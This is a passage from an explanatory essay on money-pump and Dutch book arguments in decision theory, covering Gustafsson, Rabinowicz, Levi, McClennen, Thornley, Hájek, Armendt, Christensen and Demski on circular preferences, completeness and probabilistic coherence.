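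2. Accepting the second trade therefore leads to the full professorship at a total cost of $60. Refusing it means keeping the assistant professorship at a cost of $20. The academic prefers the assistant professorship, and so would refuse.
3. Accepting the first trade therefore leads to the assistant professorship at a cost of $20, which the academic prefers to the original contract.

The academic makes one trade and stops. The preferences are still circular, but the academic has paid $20 for something they wanted.

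Planning without predicting one's later choices, which Gustafsson calls naive choice in *Money-Pump Arguments*, would not have been enough. The academic might consider all the possible results, decide that the associate professorship is acceptable, and set out to get it. But once they had it, they would think the full professorship worth another $20.

### Paying the dean to stop

Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump catches an academic who does look ahead. The dean again makes up to three offers, but stops as soon as the academic accepts one:

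1. Keep the full professorship for a fee of $20.
2. Exchange it for the associate professorship at no charge.
3. Exchange it for the assistant professorship at no charge.

The academic would accept the third offer because they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and they would take the associate one. The first offer is then a choice between the full professorship for $20 and the associate professorship for free. The academic prefers the full professorship even with the fee, so they pay $20 to keep a contract they already had.

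A myopic academic would refuse to pay a fee for nothing, refuse the associate professorship, and accept the assistant professorship for free. Demski's agent would therefore avoid this money pump, although the dean could still exploit it with the original scheme.

Backward induction often requires people to trust their own future rationality even after they have chosen irrationally, which is a strong assumption. The Upfront Money Pump only requires the academic to trust their future rationality as long as they have made no irrational choices, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the game. Suppose the academic could reach the third offer without an irrational choice. They would accept the assistant professorship there, and could have predicted this, so refusing the associate professorship was irrational after all. Now suppose they could reach the second offer without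 an irrational choice. They would have to accept the associate professorship there, so refusing to pay the $20 was irrational.

Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the start, provided that small changes in its wealth don't alter its preferences.

One objection is that the academic could not have kept the contract for free, because they had no way to make their later self refuse the assistant professorship. Gustafsson accepts that paying the fee may be sensible for someone with these preferences. He blames the preferences, because they prevent the academic from keeping the contract for free.

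### A dean who keeps asking

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes another money pump that works even on an agent with foresight. A dean holds three meetings with an academic and, if the academic refuses a trade, offers it again at the next meeting. The result depends only on how many trades the academic accepts.

| Trades accepted | Final contract | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
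| 0 | Full professorship | $0 |
| 1 | Assistant professorship | $20 |
| 2 | Associate professorship | $40 |
| 3 | Full professorship | $60 |

The academic prefers each row to the one above it, so at the last meeting they will accept whatever trade the dean offers. At the second meeting, they know they will accept the last trade, so they also accept this one, because accepting means finishing one row lower than refusing. The same reasoning applies at the first meeting, where accepting leads to three trades and refusing leads to two. The academic therefore makes all three trades and pays the full $60.

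This pump also works on a myopic academic, who finds each trade attractive on its own, so the dean can use it without knowing how far ahead the academic looks. However, a refusal no longer ends the game, which requires assuming that the academic expects to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Rabinowicz acknowledges that this assumption is controversial.

He also describes a scheme that avoids the assumption, in which the dean reverses the direction of the trades and pays a $20 bonus for each one. Every trade leads to a contract the academic likes less, so they refuse the first trade. If they had accepted all three, they would have the full professorship and an extra $60. Rabinowicz considers giving up a certain gain just as bad as accepting a certain loss. By Demski's definition, though, this academic has no strict regret, because they still have what they started with.

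### Levi's objection

Isaac Levi argued in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) that a series of trades can't show that circular preferences are irrational. As Rabinowicz reports the argument, the academic at the first meeting controls only that day's answer. They can predict their later answers but can't choose them. "Refuse all three trades" is therefore never one of their options, and they never choose something worse than an available alternative. Levi compared the $60 to a tax on certain preferences, and thought that changing one's preferences to avoid a tax was like the fox deciding that the grapes were sour. (He did think circular preferences were irrational, but for a different reason: someone offered all three contracts at once would find each of them worse than another.)

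Rabinowicz replies with a slightly different example, in which the academic could settle all three answers at the first meeting but decides on each trade as it comes. Refusing everything is then an available option, and the academic still loses $60. Levi answered that ignoring an available option is itself irrational, so the academic's mistake is deciding on each trade separately. Rabinowicz thinks this standard is too strict, because nobody considers every option they have.

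Still, Rabinowicz concedes that an academic who made one decision about all three trades would not lose the money. He concludes that the arguments support avoiding circular preferences only for people who will make their decisions one at a time. Since it is hard to settle years of decisions in advance, he thinks most people have reason to avoid such preferences.

A similar dispute concerns updating. The agent that will overprice the heavy-rain ticket after learning that it is raining could foresee the last trade and refuse the earlier ones. This works if the bookie then makes no more offers, but Skyrms asked why the bookie would stop. Suppose the bookie will offer the heavy-rain ticket at $0.70 whenever it rains, and makes each trade a cent better for the agent. Refusing the early bets no longer prevents the later offer, and each early bet is now a cent better than fair by the agent's present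 prices, so the agent accepts them. The agent then loses $0.13 if it rains and $0.04 if it doesn't.

This reply doesn't depend on backward induction, because accepting each early bet looks a cent better than refusing it, whether or not the agent expects to buy the ticket later.

### Books with only one offer

Many generalized Dutch books involve no later choice at all.

| What the book targets | Offers | Tests or draws |
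|---|---|---|
| A negative price | 1 | 1 |
| A price other than $1 for a certainty | 1 | 1 |
| A price of zero for something possible | 1 | 1 |
| Prices that don't add up | 1 | 2 |
| Values that violate averaging | 1 | 1 |
| Values that violate expected utility (as repaired) | 1 | 1 |
| Choices from a long menu that conflict with choices between two options | 2 | 0 |
| Circular preferences | 3 | 0 |
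| Violations of independence | 2 | 1, between the offers |
| Updating by the wrong rule | 3 | 1, before the last offer |

Levi's objection doesn't apply to the books with one offer, because they have no later trade for the agent to predict or refuse. The agent that pays $0.05 to get rid of a ticket would have done better to keep it, whether the ticket won or lost.

The agent might still foresee the test and reason that, since the ticket is about to pay either $1 or nothing, keeping it must be better than paying to get rid of it. Demski's rules exclude this reasoning, because the agent's choice can't depend on what the bookie will do next. Even if they allowed it, an agent that reasoned this way would no longer value the ticket at −$0.10, the price that the book was meant to show was mistaken. Foresight here gives the agent a reason to correct its price, whereas in the dean's office it let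 the academic avoid the loss without changing preferences.

The objection applies to the book for additivity more than the table suggests. In the traditional version, the bookie proposes three bets at once, and Rabinowicz points out that an agent who considered them together would refuse. He finds this version less convincing than a series of trades, because the agent has to ignore the other bets even though they are all offered at the same time. Demski's bookie makes a single offer to exchange one ticket for two. The agent considers the exchange as a whole, but under the package principle it prices the two new tickets separately, much as the agent in the traditional version decides on each bet separately. Demski's own argument for adding the prices takes three offers, because the bookie buys both tickets together and sells them back one by one.

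Several of the other books with one offer also depend on transitivity. The bookie compares ticket prices to predict that the agent will pay $0.09 for an exchange, and those comparisons are reliable only if the agent's preferences form a consistent ranking. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, the lemma that assigns values to prospects uses transitivity, which Theorem 2 establishes through a series of trades. Someone who rejects all books with several offers can still accept the book against a negative price, since it needs only a preference for losing the ticket and paying the fee. But they would need another argument for transitivity before using the books for additivity or expected utility.

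### Refusing to go on

The philosopher Frederic Schick suggested in 1986 that a victim could notice the pattern and refuse further trades. Whether this avoids a loss depends on when they stop. If the academic in the original scheme stops after one trade, they have a contract they prefer to the first one, even after paying $20. After two trades, they have the associate professorship and are $40 poorer, which they consider worse than what they started with. The only further trade on offer would return them to the full professorship at a total cost of $60.

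In 2013, Gustafsson tried to avoid such complications by removing the trades. The academic chooses one of the three contracts. Whichever they choose, they prefer another, so Gustafsson thought their preferences were defective even if nobody exploited them.

In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), Yair Levy argues that this version faces objections parallel to the old ones. Preferences between pairs of options don't determine what someone prefers when all three are available. The traveller who would feel like a coward for staying at home instead of mountaineering might happily choose Rome from the full list. Gustafsson had replied that we can suppose the person must choose something. Levy answers that being forced to choose does not make someone dissatisfied with the choice. The person could also choose at random, or by another method that doesn't depend on their pairwise preferences.

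A defender of the argument could again treat "staying at home as a coward" as a separate outcome, so that the traveller's preferences would no longer be circular. Levy accepts that this can't work in every case, since if it did, no preferences would count as circular. But someone who sees no difference between "*C* instead of *A*" and "*C* instead of *B*" may still feel differently about "*C* instead of both *A* and *B*". Levy concludes that neither version of the money pump shows what is wrong with circular preferences.

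Unlike Gustafsson's single choice, Demski's Theorem 1 provides a reply, that choices from a long menu must agree with choices between two options. But the Dutch book behind the theorem uses two offers, which brings back the problem of foresight, because an applicant who foresaw paying $5 to go back from Rome to Paris would not choose Rome in the first place.

### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen proposed a more ambitious defence, called resolute choice. A resolute agent makes a plan and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without one. In the Upfront Money Pump, the academic decides at the start to refuse all three offers. When the dean offers the assistant professorship, the academic refuses as planned and keeps the full professorship for free.

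Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all. In one form, the academic still prefers the assistant professorship but refuses it. Gustafsson considers this irrational because a person's preferences should already reflect everything they care about. The plan was attractive at first because the alternative was to pay the dean, but by the third offer the alternative is a contract the academic prefers.

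In another form, making the plan changes the academic's preferences, so they no longer want the assistant professorship. The academic then avoids being exploited by the dean, but does so by giving up the circular preferences, which is what the money-pump argument was meant to show they should do.

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen saw a plan as a reasonable compromise between a person's earlier and later selves that could benefit them all. McClennen didn't think a person had to follow a plan merely because an earlier self had adopted it.

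Resolute choice is more attractive as a defence of people who violate independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses it to argue that a rational agent need not satisfy independence. The post starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each stage depends only on what is still possible. The post argues that carrying out plans is enough to prevent exploitation, so an agent can give up the second requirement instead of independence.

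The person with Allais preferences lost money by paying $1 to change a $100 prize to an 80 per cent chance of $140, then another $1 to change it back after a successful draw. A resolute person would pay the first dollar but refuse the second trade, keeping the gamble they originally wanted and a chance of winning $140. After a successful draw, they would have to turn down a certain $100 that they would now prefer to the gamble. The post compares this to keeping any commitment that has become burdensome.

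The post also claims that someone who predicts their later choices, instead of committing to a plan, is safe from money pumps. Gustafsson's pump for independence is a counterexample. Suppose the same person starts with a 25 per cent chance of winning the second prize, which is an 80 per cent chance of $140. If they win it, the bookie will offer to exchange it for $100 at no charge. For $1 in advance, the bookie will agree not to make the offer. The person knows they would accept the $100, so refusing to pay leaves them with a 25 per cent chance of $100. They prefer their original gamble and, as before, we assume the preference is worth at least $1 to them, so they pay to keep what they already had. The post concedes that someone who plans in this way may settle for a plan that looks worse than another from the start.

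The post's main example of a resolute agent is an investor who maximizes the long-run growth of their wealth. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, this means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm is then the investor's utility function, so the investor satisfies independence and has no later temptation to resist. The person with Allais preferences is a better example of what the post defends.

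The two sides disagree about whether options that are no longer available can matter to a rational choice. Gustafsson assumes they can't, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Demski makes the same assumption in his game, where the agent chooses from the current offer alone, so his theorems don't apply to a resolute agent.

### Earlier offers that stay open

Quiggin's rule keeps all earlier offers open, so no series of trades can leave the academic with the full professorship and less money than at the start. The rule therefore blocks the original scheme, the Upfront Money Pump and the persistent dean, even if the academic has no plan. It has no effect on Dutch books with only one offer, because Demski already requires the bookie to leave the starting prospect available.

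The dean could easily leave the original contract on the desk, but many real opportunities expire. A person who turns down a job can rarely expect to get it back.

The rule is harder to apply to bets. If every earlier offer stayed open after a test, the agent could cancel a losing bet once it knew the result, so nobody could make an ordinary bet with it. To use Quiggin's rule against the Dutch book for updating, someone would have to say which offers remain open after the rain starts.

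### When neither option is better

Demski defends completeness by arguing that an agent has to choose something. Suppose the academic has an offer to join an orchestra as well as the offer of a full professorship, and doesn't prefer either to the other. They aren't indifferent, because taking $20 or $40 off one offer would not make them prefer the other. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap.

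In Demski's game, the gap counts as a tie, and the bookie decides ties. The bookie can therefore swap the academic's professorship for the orchestra, then swap it back for a $20 fee. Outside the game, the academic could make these trades but would not have to.

Gustafsson offers a pump that is supposed to force the academic to pay. The dean makes up to four offers and stops when the academic accepts one:

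1. Keep the professorship for $20.
2. Keep the professorship for $40.
3. Exchange it for the orchestra at no charge.
4. Exchange it for the orchestra for $20.

At the fourth offer, the academic might keep the professorship or pay for the orchestra. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to the orchestra with a $20 fee, and couldn't lead to anything the academic prefers to the orchestra for free. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to risk a loss with no possible gain, so the academic would accept the third offer. At the second offer, they might then either pay $40 or go on to the orchestra. By the same principle, they should pay $20 at the start to avoid the risk of paying $40.

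The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a way to avoid this outcome in 2023. The academic can adopt a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After they refuse to pay $20 for the professorship, the policy rules out paying $40 for it at the next step, so they take the orchestra at no charge. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can use backward induction.

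Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preferences therefore doesn't apply to this policy. He would still object that it breaks Decision-Tree Separability, because the academic's choice depends on past offers. But the academic uses those offers only to choose between options their preferences allow, which is a much smaller departure than refusing a contract they want.

Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid being open to a guaranteed loss, though people discussing the risks of advanced AI often claim that such theorems exist. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker don't involve losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they restrict an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. Money-pump arguments restrict preferences, but they need disputable premises about how an agent chooses over time.

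Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions assume completeness. This is true of the arguments for transitivity and for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs. But the arguments against circular strict preferences and against Allais preferences don't assume completeness, so an agent can't defend having either kind of preference by pointing out that its preferences are incomplete elsewhere.

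Demski's theorems link expected utility to a guaranteed loss, but only for agents that already have complete preferences. Having to choose something is a weak reason to assume that an agent's preferences are complete. An academic who must answer by Friday may pick the orchestra arbitrarily, but this doesn't show that they would have treated any small bonus as a reason to pick the professorship instead.

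## What a guaranteed loss shows about the agent's valuations

Suppose an agent accepts every offer, as Demski's rules require, and loses money however the tests turn out. Calling its valuations inconsistent takes a further step, since people also lose money by being generous or unlucky. Hájek breaks the whole argument into four premises:

1. The agent's degrees of belief match its prices for tickets.
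2. If those prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.
3. If there is such a set of bets, a bookie could make the agent lose, whatever happens.
4. An agent that a bookie could exploit in this way is irrational.

Together they imply that an agent is irrational if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

Premise 2 is a theorem. Premises 1 and 3 hold by stipulation in Demski's game, because he defines a probability as a price and his agent takes any trade it likes. Premise 4 is the disputed one, and its defenders disagree about what makes the agent irrational. It could be the exposure to loss, or something in the agent's valuations that the loss reveals.

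### The loss as the fault

On the practical reading, breaking the laws of probability is irrational because it leaves the agent open to losing money.

Hájek compares being open to a guaranteed loss with taking a trip to Venice. Going there creates the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which staying at home avoids, but that is hardly a good reason to cancel the trip. How much a possibility should worry someone depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. An agent that rightly thinks there are no cunning bookies nearby has little reason to worry about its prices, and if a bookie does turn up, the agent may be able to refuse the bets.

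A certain loss can also be the best choice available. Losing a penny for sure is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. If avoiding sure losses were all that mattered, an agent could do no better than to buy $1 tickets only when they were free and sell them only for the full $1. Nobody could ever profit from its prices, whatever it believed about the weather. (Demski's rules exclude this agent, because they require a single price at which it is indifferent between having the ticket and having the money.)

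### Czech books

The agent that prices a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket at $0.60 each would be guaranteed a $0.20 gain if someone bought both from it, because it would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever the weather. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". Any Dutch book made of bets the agent considers fair becomes a Czech book if the two sides swap places.

An agent whose prices obey the laws of probability can't get a guaranteed gain from bets it considers fair. On the practical reading, this looks like a reason to break the laws, and it seems to cancel out the argument that guaranteed losses are a reason to obey them.

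According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek repairs the Dutch book argument by letting the agent accept bets it considers favourable as well as those it considers fair.

| Price of each ticket | Can acceptable bets guarantee a loss? | Can acceptable bets guarantee a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | Yes, if it buys both for $1.20 | Yes, if it sells both for $1.20 |
| $0.50 | No | Yes, if it buys both for $0.90 |

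The agent with consistent prices can now have a guaranteed gain too, because it will buy each ticket for $0.45. It still can't have a guaranteed loss, because every bet it accepts has an expected value of zero or more, so the bets together can't lose in every case. An agent therefore risks a sure loss only if it breaks the laws, but it can get a sure gain without breaking them. Demski's game has this feature from the start, since his agent takes trades it strictly prefers as well as those that leave it indifferent.

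The repair restores the difference between the two agents, but it doesn't determine who will trade with them. An agent surrounded by people who offer only Czech books would do better with inconsistent prices. On the practical reading, then, whether an agent's prices are faulty depends partly on the people it trades with.

### One thing with two prices

Ramsey's essay suggests a different reading of the guaranteed loss. He wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Ramsey called this absurd before he mentioned that a cunning better could make such a person lose whatever happened. Skyrms interprets the laws as conditions for giving a betting arrangement the same value however it is described.

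Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving one thing two different evaluations at the same time, when both guide the agent's choices. A bookie can exploit this by selling the thing to the agent at the higher price, buying it back at the lower one and keeping the difference. Armendt regards the betting story as a drama that makes the fault easy to see. The objection that no such bookies exist therefore doesn't show that the agent is free of the fault.

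On this reading, a Czech book is not reassuring, because the guaranteed gain comes from the same mistake as the guaranteed loss. The agent values two tickets at $1.20 in total, although they are certain to pay $1 between them. Whether it loses or gains $0.20 depends on whether it buys or sells the tickets at that price.

Armendt charges the agent only with a flaw in its judgments, and that flaw may be minor in a complicated situation. It could even be rational to keep inconsistent prices if someone offered a large enough reward for doing so. Armendt doesn't derive the rule against a divided mind from the advantages of following it, and he thinks it would be hard to find anything more basic to derive it from.

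The divided-mind reading fits some books better than others. A ticket on "red or blue" pays exactly what the red and blue tickets pay together, so an agent that puts two prices on the same payments has a divided mind, but only if it accepts the package principle. The reading fits less clearly when the agent has a negative price, for example when it values a $1 ticket on *A* at −$0.10 and pays $0.05 to get rid of it.

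| | Keeping the ticket | Paying to lose it | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | −$0.10 | −$0.05 | Paying |
| If *A* is true | $1.00 | −$0.05 | Keeping |
| If *A* is false | $0.00 | −$0.05 | Keeping |

The agent would pay to be without the ticket when the bookie offers it as "the ticket", but when the bookie describes it by its two possible results, the agent would rather have either result than pay. To derive a contradiction, we need a principle that connects the ticket with its results. One of Ramsey's laws of preference is such a principle. If one result is better than another, getting the worse one for certain can't be preferable to a gamble between the two. The agent violates this law because it prefers $0 for certain to the ticket, which is a gamble between $1 and $0.

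Breaking that law could be a kind of inconsistency or just a very bad preference. Armendt discusses a closely related case, a price above $1 for a $1 ticket, and compares it to paying an unreliable arsonist instead of an insurer. He allows that the principle involved may go beyond consistency, but thinks its authority is hardly in doubt.

### Two prices or a missed equivalence?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases where an agent breaks the laws of probability without seeming to give the same thing two different values. For example, the agent might have the same confidence in every proposition. In Demski's game, this agent still has to compare tickets with cash. If it prices every ticket at $0.50, it values a ticket on "it will rain or it won't" half as much as a dollar, even though the ticket is sure to pay a dollar.

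The reply is weaker when the equivalence is hard to see. Suppose someone hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and prices a $1 ticket on it at $0.90. The ticket is certain to pay, so it too is as good as a dollar, but this person has no way of knowing that. Hájek asks whether the failure is a sin of commission or omission. Logically equivalent sentences can still be different sentences, and someone who prices them differently may simply have missed the connection. Most people could not hope to find and remove every such mismatch.

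This reading also requires that one agent hold both prices at the same time. If Jack's price for a $1 rain ticket is $0.30 and Jill's is $0.40, anyone can buy a ticket from Jack, sell one to Jill and keep $0.10 whatever the weather. (Hájek traces this kind of scheme to the Indian mathematician Mahaviracarya, who wrote around the end of the ninth century.) Jack and Jill together lose money, but only because they disagree. David Christensen argued in 1991 that a person's earlier and later opinions can differ just as innocently. If he is right, a guaranteed loss isn't enough to show a divided mind in the books from the previous sections that involve trades before and after a test.

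Armendt suggests reading the money pump, which also takes time, much as he reads the Dutch book. On this reading, the trades illustrate a fault in preferences that the academic has all at once, assuming those preferences stay the same while the dean makes his offers.

### A loss in some outcomes and a gain in none

The diagnosis is harder when the agent usually breaks even, like the one that gives away a ticket that pays if a coin lands on its edge.

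This agent gives the edge zero weight, so it values the ticket the same as having no ticket. No weights could justify the negative price, at which the other agent pays $0.05 to get rid of a ticket worth either $1 or $0, because every weighted average of those two amounts is at least $0.

This is why Hájek denies that such books dramatize an inconsistency, even by analogy. Armendt does count a possible loss with no prospect of gain as a bad outcome for some arguments of this type. But his principle is that exposure to such a loss isn't worth paying for, and the agent with the coin pays nothing.

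The diagnostic reading therefore supports Demski's first three laws of probability better than it supports regularity. A defender of regularity would need a separate rule against taking risks that can't pay off.

### Christensen's simple agent

Armendt takes a guaranteed loss to show a fault in the agent's evaluations of options. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, disagrees and places the fault in the beliefs behind those evaluations.

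Christensen's reason is that beliefs do much more than guide choices. A person who grows more confident that there is a stranger in the house also grows more afraid, and patients often improve because they are confident that a drug works, even when it is a placebo. Christensen thinks a being with no preferences at all could still use evidence and be more confident of some things than of others. It would have no prices to criticize, but its beliefs could be as flawed as anyone's. He had earlier imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortured people for breaking the laws of probability. The threat of torture would give everyone a practical reason to obey those laws, but it wouldn't show that there was anything wrong with the beliefs of people who broke them.

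Christensen still uses bets, but as a diagnostic device. He starts with a "simple agent", which cares only about money and values every dollar equally. If this agent is 2/3 confident in a proposition, it would be justified in regarding as fair a bet that wins $1 if the proposition is true and loses $2 if it is false. Christensen says the belief "sanctions" the bet. This is a claim about how the agent ought to evaluate the bet, and the agent may in fact evaluate it differently or never think about betting.

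Suppose a simple agent is 1/3 confident that it will rain and 1/3 confident that it won't. These beliefs sanction selling two tickets for $1 each, one that pays $3 if it rains and one that pays $3 if it doesn't. The agent would collect $2 and owe $3 whether or not it rains. Interference between the two bets can't explain the loss, as it might for a traveller who needs the bus fare, because every dollar matters equally to the agent. Christensen concludes that the beliefs themselves are defective. He sees no reason to think that the defect would disappear if someone with more complicated values held the same beliefs.

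The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the beliefs lead to the loss only in combination with the simple agent's values, so the loss doesn't show that the beliefs alone are defective. It adds that a simple agent among Czech bookies would get more of the only thing it wants by keeping these beliefs. Christensen could reply that he is looking for faulty reasoning, and that an agent can profit from faulty reasoning. The objection about values is harder to answer, because his conclusion must also apply to agents with other values.

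Calling the bets fair is also a problem, as Brian Hedden pointed out in 2013. If the agent that is 0.6 confident of rain and 0.6 confident of no rain buys a rain ticket for $0.60, it gains $0.40 with rain and loses $0.60 without. The usual calculation weights the loss by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which gives an expected value of zero. But this agent's confidence in no rain is 0.6, so the expected value is 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.6 × $0.60 = −$0.12, and the bet looks bad. The usual calculation assumes that confidence in a proposition and confidence in its opposite add up to 1, which is much of what the argument was meant to prove.

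Demski doesn't have this problem, because his agent names its prices directly, without deriving them from a formula. But he then has no reply to Christensen's point that a price is at best a sign of a belief. A being without preferences would have no probabilities by Demski's definition.

### Which valuation should change?

A book shows that some of the agent's valuations are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. The agent who prices both rain and no rain at $0.60 could lower either price to $0.40 or both to $0.50, and would need evidence about the weather to choose between these options. Someone in a desert could satisfy the laws by pricing rain at $0.99 and no rain at $0.01. No bookie could guarantee a profit from those prices, but they would be a worse guide to the desert's weather than the inconsistent prices of $0.60.

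When a book involves both beliefs and desires, even the kind of mistake the agent has made is unclear. The litigant in the repaired Theorem 5 thinks she is as likely to win as to lose, and values winning at $6 and losing at −$4. The bookie can exploit her because these values don't average to zero, which she could fix in several ways.

| What she changes | Ticket on winning | Ticket on losing | Value of winning | Value of losing |
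|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.50 | $0.50 | $6 | −$4 |
| Her confidence | $0.40 | $0.60 | $6 | −$4 |
| How much she wants to win | $0.50 | $0.50 | $4 | −$4 |
| How much she dreads losing | $0.50 | $0.50 | $6 | −$6 |

Christensen can attribute his simple agent's loss to its beliefs because he stipulates its desires in advance. The litigant's loss could reflect a problem with either her beliefs or her desires, since no one has stipulated what she desires.

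Hájek adds that a book shows irrationality in one respect at most. The agent may be doing as well as possible in every other respect, and may have no better option overall. In an extreme case, Vann McGee showed in 1999 that an infinite series of bets can guarantee a loss for an agent that spreads its confidence over infinitely many possibilities and places no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Both attitudes seem reasonable. McGee concluded that no plan for such a situation is rational, but one could instead conclude that a guaranteed loss isn't always a sign of irrationality.

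### Why an imaginary loss should matter

Demski's agent could also change its attitude to imaginary money. Demski starts with the agent's real preferences over propositions and asks how it would choose if there were money and tickets as well. The agent may give any answers that meet his eight conditions. If those answers are open to a generalized Dutch book, he shows it the book and hopes it will revise its real preferences if nothing else will remove the problem.

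An agent can often avoid a guaranteed loss by changing its answers about money while keeping its real preferences. If winning and losing are the only things the litigant has opinions about, she can change her imaginary ticket prices to $0.40 and $0.60 and still prefer victory to defeat. The agent that valued every ticket at $0 only has to start valuing them. The academic with circular preferences can't avoid a loss this way, because the money pump works whatever they say about money, as long as their answers meet the conditions. A single successful book is therefore weak evidence against an agent's real preferences. The evidence is more serious when every permitted set of answers is open to some book.

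Even then, the academic could ask why they should care. Demski conceded that an inconsistency in the thought experiments isn't directly an inconsistency in the agent's actual preferences. The diagnostic reading partly answers the academic's question. If circular preferences are already a fault, as Ramsey's laws imply, the imaginary fees only illustrate it. But those fees are unlikely to persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with circular preferences.

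Demski also suggested addressing the argument to the agent's designer, who could give it coherent preferences from the start. A designer has no attachment to circular preferences that don't exist yet, and so has less to give up than the academic. But Demski couldn't say why a designer should pay special attention to these scenarios. If the aim is to build something that does well, the practical reading's difficulties apply again. Sure losses are a good reason for worry if the agent will trade with strangers, who will look for them, but the designer of an agent that will never trade may have more urgent faults to prevent.

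In suggesting that consistency might be "contagious", Demski replaces the imaginary money with a real good that the agent values independently of everything else. Suppose the academic wants more free time whichever contract they hold, and would give up 20 minutes a week for each change of contract. The dean could then run the money pump using free time instead of money. After three trades the academic would have the original contract and an hour less free time every week, a loss that matters to them. Their consistent preference for free time would give them a reason to make their preferences about jobs consistent too.

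The spread depends on how independent the good is. If the academic wanted the assistant professorship partly for its shorter hours, losing the first 20 minutes might change what they thought of the next offer, and the dean's plan could fail. What people can trade also matters. A colleague can promise to teach the academic's class if it rains. This is in effect a rain ticket that gives the academic free time, so the books about probability have a real counterpart. The book for expected utility has no such counterpart, because no colleague can give the litigant a victory in court in exchange for an hour a week.
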